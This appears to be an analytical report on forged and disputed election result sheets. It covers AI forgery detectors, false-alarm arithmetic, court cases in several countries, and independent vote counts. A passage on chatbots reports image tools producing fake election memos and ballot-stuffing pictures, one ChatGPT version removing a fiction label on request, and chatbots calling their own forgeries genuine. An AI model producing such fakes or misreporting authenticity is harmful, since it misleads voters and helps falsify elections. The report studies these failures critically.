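| DDA | 73% | 59% |
| B-Free | 65% | 51% |
| MIRROR | 56% | 49% |
| OmniAID | 38% | 29% |
| DRCT | 14% | 19% |
| Effort | 3% | 5% |

The detector Effort did no better on documents than flagging 5% of them at random. The better detectors all did worse on documents than on ordinary scenes. They also found fewer forgeries when the AI had changed the image only slightly. With one generator, DDA found 58% of the forged documents at the generator's strongest setting but only 23% at its weakest.

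Fu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the amount of text. The AI versions differed from the originals mostly around letters and lines, and large blank areas contained few clues. Most of the detectors therefore worked better on dense text. They also gave different scores to different parts of the same genuine page. To keep false positives at 5%, B-Free needed a threshold of 0.78 on areas without text and 0.21 on areas full of it. An election body that used a detector with its default settings would not know how many genuine sheets it would flag. It would have to measure the false positive rate on its own forms, photographed by its own officials.

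Fu and colleagues' full benchmark contains about 27,000 AI-made or AI-edited documents and a similar number of real ones, so guessing would be right half the time. PROBE, the best of nine existing detectors, was right 70% of the time on average, but its accuracy ranged from 99.5% in the test with documents generated by Seedream 4.5 to 51% in the test with GPT-Image-2. A detector that Fu and colleagues trained on documents averaged 85%, but only about 60% in the test with Google's Nano-Banana-2.

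Detectors had the most trouble with documents that had never been on paper. Several did worse than guessing when these documents had been edited by AI, and the new detector scored 50% on those edited with Nano-Banana-2. This is a concern for any election body that replaces photographs of paper sheets with electronic forms.

Nobody appears to have tested these detectors on election result sheets. Forgeries might be easier to detect on result sheets than on receipts, because every station uses the same printed form and a detector could learn what it looks like. But the vote counts are a few handwritten digits in mostly empty boxes, and most of the detectors do worst on blank areas.

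### Compression, photographs and printing

Images usually pass through other software before an analyst sees them, and this can remove the patterns that detectors need. Fu and colleagues left out many older detectors because their accuracy drops to nearly 50% after even mild JPEG compression, the usual way of reducing a photograph's file size.

Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Any AI-Counterfeited Text Image*, built a much larger collection with 793,731 forgeries, some of them of handwriting. It includes 12,000 that people made by hand with commercial apps, in some cases with later processing such as sending the image through social media. A detector had to decide whether each image was real, fully generated or partly edited. The best one, which the researchers had designed themselves, performed as follows:

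| Test images | Correct |
|---|---|
| Same generators and image types as in training | 93% |
| New generators | 81% |
| New generators and new image types | 68% |
| Made with commercial apps | 62% |

The detector also rarely found the altered words in images from commercial apps, where its F1 score for locating them was 12%, compared with 84% on familiar images. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to both the apps' unfamiliar generators and the processing the apps apply afterwards, but the test does not separate the two. In a real dispute, an analyst would rarely know which generator a forger had used, so the lower rows are more realistic.

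Printing is a bigger problem for result sheets. In Fu and colleagues' comparison of documents with ordinary scenes, the AI changed an image after somebody had photographed the real document. If a forger prints a false sheet and an official scans it for the results portal, the falsification happens before the scan, and the image itself is unaltered. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, notes that high-quality reprinting and lamination can suppress some of the traces left by AI editing. None of the detection rates above measure how well a detector would do on a false sheet that had been printed and scanned.

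*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) notes that public collections of identity documents mostly reproduce the layout, and only rarely real documents' manufacturing and security features. It also found that sellers of fake documents still seemed to rely mainly on templates and ordinary editing software. Special paper or a raised seal could therefore reveal a forged result sheet to someone who handles it at a collation centre, but not to someone who has only an image of it.

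### People as judges

People do not reliably distinguish genuine documents from synthetic ones by eye. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), participants wrongly called genuine receipts and lists synthetic in 51.3% of cases. Their reasons included creases, blurred patches and misaligned text, which are all normal on thermal paper. Result sheets that officials have folded, carried and photographed in bad light would have the same flaws. Telling people to look more closely might well lead to more false accusations of forgery.

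*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether professionals would notice forged financial documents. AI agents edited 47 genuine documents to create 134 forgeries in the names of three invented loan applicants. Three people with experience of checking loans each reviewed one applicant's file without knowing that anything was false. Of their 132 judgements, 14 (10.6%) mentioned real evidence of forgery.

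All 14 involved account or tax numbers that did not match. The reviewers also complained about the appearance of some pages, but the originals had the same shading and layout.

| Inconsistency in the forged document | Judgements | With real evidence of forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers disagree within the document | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Numbers disagree only with other documents | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

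Three reviewers are too few to show how loan checkers perform in general, and the study included no genuine documents, so it could not measure false alarms. The reviewers earned at most $30 each, which may not have encouraged them to be careful. The caveat about Ren's connection with Scam.ai also applies here. But the pattern in the table is plausible, and it suggests that election staff would do better to compare a sheet's station code, officer's name and totals with other records than to study its appearance. This comparison, most of which a computer can do, would have caught the mismatched numbers that the reviewers overlooked, but not a forgery that was consistent throughout.

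### Watermarks and chatbots

Some AI companies put a visible label on the images their systems produce. Others store information about the image's origin in the file, or hide a pattern in the pixels that only software can read. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* reported that images from GPT-4o carried origin information in a common industry format called C2PA, but that people needed a special tool to see it and might find ways to remove it. Screenshots and printed copies do not preserve this information. Hidden patterns are harder to lose, though heavy processing can weaken them. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer need not add any mark.

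An AI system's mark on an image of a result sheet shows only that the system processed the image. A party agent who uses AI to sharpen a dim photograph of a genuine sheet could produce an image with the same mark as a forger's. The lack of a mark is also no evidence that a sheet is genuine.

The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026 and repeated some of the tests in October. One of the researchers reports the results in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Six chatbots consistently refused to endorse false written claims about rigged voting machines and similar subjects. But every tool the researchers tested for images, video or audio produced convincing false content, including a picture of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo on an official-looking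 letterhead about millions of ineligible voters.

The refusals also varied between versions of the same product. One version of ChatGPT offered to label the memo as fictional and would not remove the label, while a faster version removed it on request. OpenAI had fixed this by October, when ChatGPT answered such requests with cartoons or refused them. Gemini and Meta AI had become more permissive. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused in April, although some of the text was garbled.

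When the researchers showed the false images to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic, most chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had made themselves. The chatbots failed again after a Californian law began requiring companies to provide origin data and free detection tools. ChannelNews reports that GPT-Image-2 classified its own forged documents as genuine nearly 85% of the time. A chatbot's answer is therefore very weak evidence for a voter or journalist trying to check a suspicious result sheet.

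The Brennan Center's examples did not include a result sheet, but forging one is similar to making the false memo, since both are official forms with text and numbers. Refusals by well-known chatbots would stop only people who have no other tool.

### False alarms among 100,000 genuine sheets

As with tests on individual polling stations, a false positive rate of 1% means 1,000 false alarms among 100,000 genuine sheets. If each takes ten minutes to check against the paper original, checking them all takes 167 hours, or about one day for 20 people. The 5% rate in Fu and colleagues' tests would produce 5,000 false alarms, which would take the same staff more than five days to check.

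Suppose there are also 200 forged sheets, each moving 60 votes from one candidate to another. Together they change the margin between the two candidates by 24,000 votes. Suppose too that the detector finds 60% of the forged sheets, which is about the best result for documents in Fu and colleagues' comparison at a 5% false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Genuine sheets flagged | Forged sheets flagged | Share of flagged sheets that are forged |
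|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 120 | 10.7% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 120 | 2.3% |
| 7% | 7,000 | 120 | 1.7% |

The first row is optimistic, because a stricter threshold that flags fewer genuine sheets also catches fewer forgeries. In every row, 80 forged sheets go undetected, and these still shift the margin by 9,600 votes.

False alarms may also cluster in particular places. Sheets that were out of position caused many of the false alarms in Cantú's test on the 2015 election. If officials in one district have worse cameras or a different batch of forms, the detector may flag hundreds of sheets there and almost none elsewhere, which would look like organised fraud.

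A flagged sheet is only a reason to retrieve the paper original and compare it with the agents' copies. If the election body published the list of flagged sheets before checking them, a losing candidate could present 1,000 genuine sheets as officially suspected forgeries.

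## Disputes over real and forged result sheets

Nobody appears to have published a confirmed AI-made result sheet from any election held in 2025 or 2026. Colombia's election body announced that AI-altered sheets were circulating, but it did not show any. In Nigeria, the election commission's own staff put AI-generated images into an official election record in 2026, but these were photographs in the voter register.

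### AI-generated photographs in Nigeria's voter register

INEC posted its preliminary register online on 26 October 2026 so people could report errors before the general election in early 2027. Screenshots of entries with strange photographs soon spread on social media, some apparently from Edo State. People also complained about duplicate entries and dead voters.

INEC said its biometric identification system had found the irregular records. *INEC flags 268 voter records over suspected AI-generated photos* (Innocent, 2026) reports that the system flagged 268 records and that staff were still working out what was wrong with each one. The total therefore includes other irregularities as well as AI-generated photographs.

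Lawrence Bayode, the commission's technology director, blamed some of its registration officers. *INEC blames registration officers for AI-generated photos in voters’ register* (Ayobami, 2026) reports that they had used their own login details to enter the records. Bayode said that some of the pictures were AI-generated, that others were just "very bad registration", and that people had misused a special procedure for voters with missing fingers. He said that the commission knew how the officers had done it, but that he did not know why.

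By 11 November the commission had identified officials in about ten states and promised to discipline them, according to allAfrica's *INEC Identifies Staff Behind Fake Voters' Register Photos in 10 States* (2026). It had also removed the questionable photographs but decided to keep genuine portraits that phone software had only improved. It plans to certify the final register on 15 December.

None of this shows that anyone falsified a vote. The register for the 2023 election had more than 93 million names, so 268 false entries could hardly affect a national result. A false entry helps a cheat only if somebody votes in that name or adds it to the accreditation record. The accreditation device checks fingerprints and faces, and an invented face should match nobody who turns up, so the cheat would probably need help from polling station officials. The procedure for people with missing fingers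 is more worrying because it weakens the fingerprint check.

Bayode said that commission staff had begun cleaning the register before publishing it, but the public found suspicious photographs in the published version. Nobody knows how many photographs were convincing enough to get past both the system and the public.

### Colombia's claim about AI-altered sheets

Colombia held the first round of its presidential election on 31 May 2026. Two days later President Gustavo Petro questioned the register and the software on social media, and the election body, the Registraduría Nacional, replied with its *Comunicado a la opinión pública* (2026). In it, the Registraduría said it had evidence that people were posting AI-altered copies of Form E-14, the Colombian result sheet. The statement includes no image, polling table number or count of the forgeries, and it does not explain how staff knew the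 copies were altered with AI.

The claim is plausible, because changing one number in a photograph of a form is now easy. But the election body made the claim while defending itself against the president, and independent observers did not confirm it. Eight days later, MOE, Colombia's main domestic observer group, expressed concern about AI-manipulated content in general in its *Informe para la Décimo Quinta Comisión Nacional de Coordinación y Seguimiento* (2026), without mentioning result sheets.

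The election body, the Registraduría Nacional, could easily have proved its claim by publishing the table numbers of the supposed forgeries, so that anyone could compare them with the official copies. MOE reports that the forms from all 122,020 polling tables were open to the public. The Registraduría's guide for polling officials, *¿Por qué no diligenciar las casillas donde no hay votación* (2026), adds that party witnesses may photograph the form and that all three official copies go online.

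Public sheets also help people find problems in the official record. The day after the 21 June runoff, *Ojo, hay un par de actas E-14 que presentan alteraciones, ¿cómo verlas?* (Méndez Sastoque, 2026) reported alterations on a couple of E-14 forms. In another dispute, covered in Semana's *Registraduría deja sin piso técnico los trinos de Petro* (2026), the election body rejected the president's claims about the forms and about hashes, short codes that change if the file changes.

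MOE found innocent explanations for several suspicious numbers from the first round. Social media users had claimed that officials secretly created 696 extra polling places. In fact, 116 consulates had opened for six additional days, and the files listed each day at each consulate as a separate entry (116 × 6 = 696). The alleged 885,000 new voters were a technical projection for the same early voting abroad, and the files labelled them as such.

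MOE also looked at polling tables where some candidates had no votes. On average, about 197 people voted at each table. If support were spread evenly, a candidate with 0.1% of the vote would get no votes at about 82% of tables, and one with 1% would get none at about 14%. A candidate with 5% would get none at only about five of the 122,020 tables. MOE found a similar pattern in the real results, where candidates with fewer votes overall had zeros at more tables.

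### Documented uses of AI elsewhere

The AI fakes that fact-checkers have documented are mostly audio, video and pictures of people, but some allege a falsified count. EFE's *No es el registrador nacional de Colombia hablando sobre manipular las elecciones* (2026) examines a fake recording of Colombia's chief election official discussing how to rig the result. The recording began circulating in March, when people used it to allege fraud in the legislative elections, and returned after the presidential vote. La República's *No, Keiko Fujimori no coordinó con diplomáticos y EEUU el envío* (2026) examines a recording in which an AI-generated voice of the Peruvian candidate seems to arrange for fraudulent result sheets. The voice was enough to spread the allegation without any actual sheets.

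Fake endorsements were the most common use of AI in Brazil's 2026 campaign, according to Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026). OECD's *AI-Generated Disinformation Used in 2025 Cameroon Presidential Election* (2025), an AI-written database entry, describes parties inventing large crowds at their events. An analysis of 2025 elections by CETaS, a British research centre, focuses on financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout and more sophisticated disinformation.

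So far, forged sheets are mainly the subject of warnings. Agbo (2026), in *AI-generated fake results, deepfakes could fuel 2027 election misinformation*, quotes the Nigerian publisher Dapo Olorunyomi warning that people could use AI to fabricate results. The concern is reasonable, but it is a prediction about 2027. The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it may seem, because although crude forgeries are easy to expose, a good one might never be confirmed as false if the station's official sheet is not public.

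Courts and election observers have already dealt with disputes over result sheets that people altered or allegedly forged without AI. These disputes show which kinds of evidence can settle such cases.

### Malawi, 2019

Malawians called their presidential election of May 2019 the Tipp-Ex election, after the correction fluid on many of its result sheets. The election commission declared Peter Mutharika the winner with 38.6% of the vote, ahead of Lazarus Chakwera with 35.4% and Saulos Chilima with 20.2%. Chakwera and Chilima challenged the result in court. The commission replied that officials had merely corrected mistakes.

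In February 2020 the Constitutional Court annulled the election, finding the irregularities "so widespread, systematic and grave" that nobody could trust the result. The judges had also seen handwritten changes, missing signatures and duplicate forms that officials had used in place of the originals. The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the decision in May.

The appearance of the sheets was therefore central to the case. The judges had to decide whether the commission had been entitled to rely on sheets with so many unexplained alterations, and they faulted it for accepting them. They did not have to determine from the correction fluid who had stolen votes, or how many.

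It is less clear whether the alterations changed the winner. Chakwera won the new election in June 2020 with about 59% of the vote and Chilima as his running mate. Running separately in 2019, the two had officially received a combined 55.6%. Mutharika's share rose only from 38.6% to about 40%. The comparison is rough because the alliances had changed, but such small shifts are what one would expect if many of the alterations were clerical, like most of those in the Kenyan image study of 2013.

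If somebody had replaced the sheets with clean forgeries, the judges would not have had this evidence.

### Kenya, 2022

William Ruto beat Raila Odinga by about 233,000 votes in August 2022. Odinga's side claimed that hackers had intercepted the Forms 34A on their way to the results portal and replaced the figures. If they had, the images on the portal would differ from the paper forms.

A comparison supervised by the registrar of Kenya's Supreme Court found no significant differences between the original result forms and the copies posted online. The court also ordered a recount at 15 polling stations, which did not support the allegations. Odinga's lawyers had submitted forms that matched neither the originals nor the other copies. Some of the computer logs that his side offered as proof of hacking were also forged, or dated from the 2017 election.

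The judges decided this case using second copies of the forms, which let them reject the forged ones without assessing their ink, handwriting or pixels. Perfect forgeries made by an image generator would have failed in the same way.

The comparison could not expose a presiding officer who had written the same false numbers on every copy, since only the ballots would reveal that. Fifteen stations out of more than 46,000 is a small sample for this purpose. If 1% of all sheets had been false in this way, a random sample of 15 would have had only a 14% chance of including at least one. But these stations were chosen because the petitioners had complained about them, so finding nothing there is stronger evidence than finding nothing in a random sample.

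### Venezuela, 2024

Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024 drew suspicion on statistical grounds within hours. That night, with about 80% of the tallies counted, the electoral council declared that Nicolás Maduro had beaten Edmundo González.

| Candidate | Votes announced | Share of the 10,058,774 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolás Maduro | 5,150,092 | 51.20000% |
| Edmundo González | 4,445,978 | 44.20000% |
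| All others | 462,704 | 4.60000% |

Each count equals a one-decimal percentage of the total vote, rounded to the nearest whole vote. A step of 0.1 percentage points is about 10,059 votes, so one candidate's count has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching one of these rounded values. The chance for two candidates is about 1 in 100 million, and the third count follows from the other two.

One fairly innocent possibility is that somebody at the council had only the total and the rounded percentages, and calculated the votes from them. That would still mean the announced votes were not the sum of the tallies, but people needed the result sheets to tell who had won.

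Venezuelan voting machines print a result sheet when voting ends, with a QR code that contains the vote counts. Party witnesses are entitled to a copy. Opposition volunteers collected copies from more than four-fifths of the machines and posted the images online. The Associated Press decoded the QR codes in almost 24,000 of the images, which covered 79% of the machines.

| | González | Maduro |
|---|---|---|
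| Official result, updated on 2 August | 5.33 million | 6.41 million |
| Opposition's sheets, decoded by the Associated Press | 6.89 million | 3.13 million |

The missing sheets cannot explain the difference. González has more votes on these sheets alone than in the whole official result. If the other 21% of machines recorded as many votes on average, they hold about 2.7 million, and Maduro would still have lost even if he had won all of them. So either the sheets or the official result must be false on an enormous scale.

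The government said the opposition had forged the sheets. Jorge Rodríguez, the president of the National Assembly, pointed to defects such as missing signatures, and prosecutors later obtained a warrant for González's arrest partly on charges of forging documents. Missing signatures are weak evidence of forgery, since they were common on genuine sheets in Kenya. The QR codes make the sheets quick to add up, but they don't prove the sheets are genuine, because anyone can put false numbers into a QR code.

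A United Nations panel of experts examined a small sample of the sheets and found that all had the security features of originals. The Carter Center, which had observed the election, obtained some of the printed originals and showed them at an OAS meeting in October 2024. It considered the opposition's figures genuine.

The strongest evidence that the opposition's sheets are real is that the government never published competing ones. The electoral council had the machines' records, and the ruling party had its own witnesses. If the opposition had invented a sheet, either could have exposed it by showing the real one for the same machine. The council published no results by polling station and blamed a cyberattack. In August, the Supreme Court endorsed Maduro's victory after a closed-door review.

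The copies from party witnesses are therefore about the best evidence available without the ballots, and they show that González won by a wide margin. González fled to Spain, and Maduro still began another term in January 2025.

### Cameroon, 2025

Issa Tchiroma Bakary, a former minister, tried something similar after Cameroon's presidential election of 12 October 2025. He declared victory two days later. APAnews reported that from 19 October he published what he described as original result sheets from 18 departments with about 80% of the electorate. These sheets gave him large majorities. The Constitutional Council declared President Paul Biya the winner by 53.7% to 35.2%.

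These figures are hard to reconcile. If Tchiroma won just over half the vote in those departments and turnout there was average, he would have about 40% of the national vote even if nobody voted for him anywhere else. Unless he left out many stations where he did badly, either his sheets or the official totals must contain false numbers.

The ruling party alleged that Tchiroma's figures came ready-made from a shadowy polling firm, according to Semafor's *Cameroon election tensions mount as opposition leader claims victory* (2025). It also argued that only its own figures were reliable, because no other party could put representatives in every polling station. If that was true, the ruling party also held the only party copy of the result sheet at many stations, and those sheets would be the easiest to falsify without anyone being able to prove it.

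Seneweb reports that Cameroonians may legally publish the results from each polling station, but may not announce the overall result before the Constitutional Council does. The distinction was unclear in practice, and the media regulator accused people who shared unofficial results of misleading the public.

As far as is publicly known, nobody compared Tchiroma's sheets with the official copies station by station. The Council rejected every petition, which settled the dispute legally but left it unresolved on the evidence. International IDEA's *Cameroon* (2025) notes that African Union and regional observers broadly approved of the election, while domestic monitors did not. At least 48 people died in the violence that followed.

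Tchiroma's case is weaker than González's. Both published result sheets in bulk, but the Venezuelan sheets came from machines in a standard format that journalists could decode and outside experts could check for security features. The Cameroonian sheets seem to have had no comparable outside check.

Uganda's dispute is also unresolved. allAfrica reported that after the January 2026 election, the opposition National Unity Platform rejected the result because the election commission had announced it without presenting the polling stations' declaration forms. In May, the opposition was still demanding polling-station results to check President Yoweri Museveni's reported 71.65% of the vote, according to Entebbe News (2026). The party had its own forms, but they are of little use in settling the dispute until there are official forms to compare them with.

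### Genuine records dismissed as fakes

AI forgeries also give officials a new reason to reject genuine sheets. Akintunde Babatunde, who heads a Nigerian journalism centre, warns in allAfrica's *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026) that "genuine evidence can be dismissed as AI-generated". His example is a Nigerian lawmaker who made inflammatory remarks at a rally and then claimed that the clips were manipulated. Ordinary people also doubt genuine material, but in good faith. Chequeado's *Segundo panorama anti desinformación de cara a las elecciones legislativas* (2025) reports that real pictures of a rally by Argentina's governing party led to suspicions of AI.

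No confirmed case of this kind involves a result sheet. The Venezuelan and Cameroonian authorities alleged forgery and invention without mentioning AI, but AI would make such allegations easier to believe. In 2024 it was reasonable to ask how the Venezuelan opposition could have forged more than 20,000 detailed sheets within days. A government facing the same evidence now could answer that AI had generated them. A large number of sheets is therefore weaker evidence of authenticity than it used to be, and independent copies of the same sheet matter more.

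Detection software cannot reliably protect a genuine sheet from the accusation that it was made with AI. Schenk (2026), in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, reports that Google's chatbot gave contradictory answers about whether a video file contained the company's hidden AI watermark. Under certain conditions, it consistently gave both false positives and false negatives. A party could keep asking until it got the answer it wanted, then publish a screenshot.

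INEC's distinction between invented faces and phone-enhanced portraits would also be useful for photographs of result sheets, although enhancement can be more serious there. A slightly altered face still identifies the voter, but if the software redraws a blurred 3 as an 8, the photograph shows the wrong result.

An election body that calls a sheet an AI fake should therefore have to name the polling station and publish its own copy, preferably with the agents' signatures. Colombia's election body could have done this in June 2026, and Venezuela's government could have done it for thousands of sheets. If the authorities are under suspicion, somebody also has to compare their copy with the agents' copies or the ballots.

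A document can also be authentic and still contain impossible numbers. After the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the unofficial results from Wyandot County, Ohio, showed more votes than ballots in some races. Lead Stories found in *WRONG Wyandot County, Ohio, Unofficial Results Show More Votes Than Ballots* (2026) that the document was real, but staff had left mock results in the totals. Anyone who judged the document only by its contents might have mistaken it for a forgery or proof of fraud.

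## Field trials of independent counts and audits

Kenya's Supreme Court rejected the forged 2022 result sheets after comparing them with second copies of the same forms. Observers can similarly check a national result using copies from a small share of polling stations, as long as they choose the stations at random and the falsifier cannot influence the choice.

### Random samples of result sheets

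Suppose falsifiers altered 5% of a country's result sheets, and observers have independent copies from randomly chosen stations. Each official sheet then has a 95% chance of matching its copy. The chance that 59 sheets all match is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.9%, so comparing 59 sheets finds at least one alteration with a probability of 95%. If s is the share of altered sheets, the number needed for that probability is:

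n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − s)

| Share of sheets altered | Sheets to compare |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

These numbers are practically the same for a country with 10,000 stations as for one with 100,000.

The sample remains effective even against a falsifier who uses a generative model, because forged numbers, however plausible, have to match the observers' copies exactly to escape detection. Honest clerical errors also cause mismatches, so observers have to check how large the differences are and who gains from them.

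Observers can also use the sample to estimate the national result. If a candidate's share varies between stations with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and observers collect results from 1,500 stations of similar size, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × 20 ÷ √1,500 = 1.0 percentage point

The estimate can expose falsification that the comparison of sheets misses. Observers have to be at the station to get their copy, so by election night everyone there knows that the station is in the sample. A falsifier at the collation centre could then alter only the sheets from stations outside the sample. Every comparison would match, but the official total would differ from the honest result shown by the sample.

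### Letters to polling officials in Afghanistan

Callen and Long tested whether the threat of such a comparison deters fraud. Many candidates in Afghanistan's parliamentary election of September 2010 had a reason to cheat, because each province elected several members and the last winner often beat the first loser by only a few votes. Officials counted the ballots at the polling centre, posted a copy of each result sheet outside and sent other copies to the provincial capital. The ballots stayed at the polling centre, so anyone who wanted to change the result during collation only had to change the sheets.

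The researchers' staff photographed the posted sheets the morning after the election. About a month later, the researchers compared the photographs with the results on the election commission's website. Of 346 polling stations with both records, 74 (21%) showed no change. In the most common pattern, found at 127 stations, some candidates gained votes while others lost a smaller number. In one case, the posted sheet had votes for several candidates, while the version in Kabul had none and named a different polling centre manager.

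While voting was still going on, the staff delivered letters to 238 of the 471 polling centres, chosen at random, to tell the managers that researchers would photograph the result sheets the next day and look for discrepancies. The staff went to all 471 centres the next day, but the other managers had no warning.

The letter most clearly reduced theft and damage of election materials by candidates' agents, which occurred at 18.9% of centres without a letter and 8.1% of centres with one. The candidate with the best political connections in each province also received about 5 fewer votes per station at centres with a letter, a fall of roughly a quarter. That estimate is much less certain, since its 95% interval runs from about 11 fewer votes to 1 more. Leaving out the most extreme counts gives an interval that only just excludes zero.

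The evidence on altered sheets is weaker still. Many sheets were missing, so the staff could photograph only 20% of sheets at centres with a letter and 15% at the others. The letter therefore affected which sheets the researchers could examine, and may also have affected the fraud. Allowing for this, the researchers estimate that the letter prevented between 9 and 17 altered votes per station for candidates connected to the provincial official in charge of collation. The 95% interval runs from 32 fewer altered votes to 8 more.

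Because Afghanistan was at war, the experiment included only centres in provincial capitals with the best security rating. Fraud may respond differently in villages that the government does not control. Fraud did not seem to move to nearby centres. The best-connected candidate received about seven fewer votes where another centre within a kilometre had received a letter, which suggests that managers warned one another.

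The project cost just over $100,000, or about $210 per centre. The largest foreign observer mission had a budget of roughly $10 million and reached about 85 centres, though it also had other tasks.

### A larger trial in Uganda

In *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology* (2016), Callen, Gibson and colleagues repeated the experiment at 1,001 polling centres during Uganda's February 2011 presidential election. One group of managers received a letter about the photographs. A second received a reminder that misreporting results could bring a fine of about $1,000, five years in prison or both. A third received both messages, and 320 centres received no letter.

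Ugandan law requires managers to post the result sheet, but 77.5% of the sheets were missing when the researchers came to photograph them. A letter reduced the share of missing sheets by 5.6 percentage points across the full sample, and by 10.8 points outside the north, where the researchers had chosen centres differently. Most voters still had no posted result to compare with the official one.

The letter about penalties did not mention any comparison of results, but it worked about as well as the one about photographs. Managers may simply have been reacting to outsiders who arrived with a letter and asked for a signature.

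Callen and colleagues also looked at the last two digits of the winning candidate's count. A high share of neighbouring pairs, such as 34 or 21, may indicate invented numbers, and the letters reduced that share by 7.9 percentage points. This is indirect evidence at best, since the same pattern was weak in the Nigerian sheets that Beber and Scacco studied.

On average, the letters had no measurable effect on the official vote for President Yoweri Museveni. When the researchers excluded the centres where he had the most and the fewest votes, the letter about photographs reduced his vote by about 3%, which they call weak support for their hypothesis. The reductions were larger on the sheets they photographed, from 26 to 49 votes against an average of 307. The official results for the same stations showed smaller reductions. Higher officials may have added back some of the votes that the letters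 had deterred polling officials from inventing, but the researchers had no other evidence of this. The photographed stations were also not a random sample.

At about $40 per centre, the trial was even cheaper than the Afghan one. The two trials suggest that telling officials somebody will check their result sheets makes them more likely to leave the sheets in place, and may reduce fraud in favour of the best-connected candidates. Neither trial shows that these warnings can change who wins a national election.

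### Zambia's independent count of August 2026

In an independent count, observers watch officials count ballots at a random sample of polling stations and report the results announced there. They do not count ballots themselves or ask people how they voted. The Christian Churches Monitoring Group, a coalition of Zambian faith-based organisations, did this for the presidential election of 13 August 2026. According to its preliminary statement (CCMG 2026), the group sent monitors to 1,500 of the country's 13,529 polling stations, allocated among provinces in proportion to their number of stations. The monitors arrived at 5:30 in the morning, checked that the ballot box was empty, and stayed until officials had announced the result. Officials posted the result publicly at 96% of the stations, far more often than in Uganda.

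The group finished its estimate before the official result was ready but withheld the estimate until the electoral commission announced that result. CCMG (2026) then published the comparison on 20 August, based on results from 1,491 stations.

| | Independent count | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 53.5% ± 0.6 | 57.2% |
| Hakainde Hichilema, the president | 56.0% ± 1.7 | 60.5% |
| Brian Mundubile, his main rival | 42.3% ± 1.7 | 37.9% |

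All three official figures are outside the margins. The difference in turnout equals about 330,000 ballots. Adding all of them to Hichilema's total would raise his share from 56% to about 59%, which is just within sampling error of 60.5%.

The margin of 1.7 points is wider than the one point in the example because Zambian stations differ more. If it is a 95% margin, it corresponds to a spread of about 33 points between stations. The sampled stations had around half a million voters, and a random sample of that many individual ballots would have a margin of less than 0.2 points. But people who vote at the same station tend to vote alike, so each extra ballot from a station adds little information.

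CCMG traced the discrepancy to 30 of the 226 constituencies, where official turnout was roughly ten points or more above the highest plausible value. In Solwezi North, official turnout was 93%, against an estimate of 46%. In those 30 constituencies, turnout had officially risen by an average of six points since 2021, while it had fallen by 15 points in the rest of the country. In Lusangazi Central, the added votes reversed the result, from about 64% for Mundubile's party to 51% for Hichilema's.

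A plot of official turnout and vote share would probably have shown some of these constituencies as outliers. The governing party could have answered that it had mobilised its supporters there, and no one could have refuted that from the official numbers alone. The monitors at the stations, however, had seen ordinary turnout.

For four constituencies, observers also obtained the commission's record of each station's results, which allowed an exact comparison for 24 sampled stations.

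| Constituency | Stations compared | Stations where votes for the governing party had increased |
|---|---|---|
| Lufwanyama East | 6 | 6 |
| Lufwanyama West | 4 | 2 |
| Kalomo Central | 5 | 2 |
| Mongu Central | 9 | 0 |

The ten increases ranged from 70 to 401 votes and averaged 178. The votes for Mundubile's party at these stations had not changed. This suggests that officials or others changed one number on the way to the constituency total, or at the tally centre, rather than stuffing ballot boxes. Five of the ten increases were multiples of ten, which leave the last digit unchanged, so a last-digit test would have had little to detect. One other station had ten extra votes for Mundubile's party, which could easily be a clerical error.

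Mongu Central is the strangest case. Its official turnout was 89.8%, compared with an estimate of 56%, yet all nine sampled stations matched. Even if every falsified station reported 100% turnout, about three-quarters of stations would have to be false to produce the official figure. The chance that none of nine random stations would be false is then well below 1 in 100,000. CCMG does not explain the discrepancy. Falsifiers may have avoided the stations where they had seen monitors, or changed the constituency total without touching the station results. Either way, comparing sheets alone would have missed the discrepancy that the turnout estimate revealed.

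The count did not support the opposition's claim either. The day after the election, Mundubile declared himself the winner based on his own party's tabulation, according to allAfrica's *Zambia Opposition Leader Claims Election Victory Amid Reports of Violence* (2026). The monitors' figures put him almost 14 points behind. The method does not always indicate a problem. After the previous election, CCMG (2021) reported that the official results reflected the ballots cast.

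The president was winning without the extra votes, but Africa Confidential's *HH's poll overkill threatens legitimacy* (2026) suggests that his party panicked over the two-thirds parliamentary majority it needs to change the constitution. Some seats now depend on the national presidential vote, so the extra votes could help the party reach that majority even though they did not change who won the presidency.

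### Weaknesses of independent counts

Monitors need permission to enter polling stations. Two months before the Zambian election, the commission introduced online accreditation that required a separate application and photograph for each monitor, which was difficult for people without reliable internet access. On election day, presiding officers initially turned away 11 accredited monitors. At two stations in Kalomo Central, supporters of the governing party chased out the monitors and the other parties' agents before the count.

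Nine of the 1,500 stations are missing from the estimate, too few to explain the Zambian discrepancy. Even if every registered voter at those nine had voted for Hichilema, his estimated share would rise by only about half a point. But a government can prevent a valid count by refusing accreditation altogether or keeping monitors out of whole regions.

Ballots stuffed before the count are harder to detect, because monitors report what officials found in the box, including any false ballots. If officials stuff boxes only where nobody is watching, the monitored sample will show lower turnout than the official total, as in the Moscow experiment of 2011. If they manage to stuff boxes at monitored stations at the same rate as elsewhere, the independent count will appear to confirm the official result. Investigators then have to examine the ballots themselves. Callen and Long recount that after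 Afghanistan's 2009 presidential election, an investigation that physically inspected a random sample of ballots cut Hamid Karzai's share from 53% to 47%, below the level he needed to avoid a runoff.

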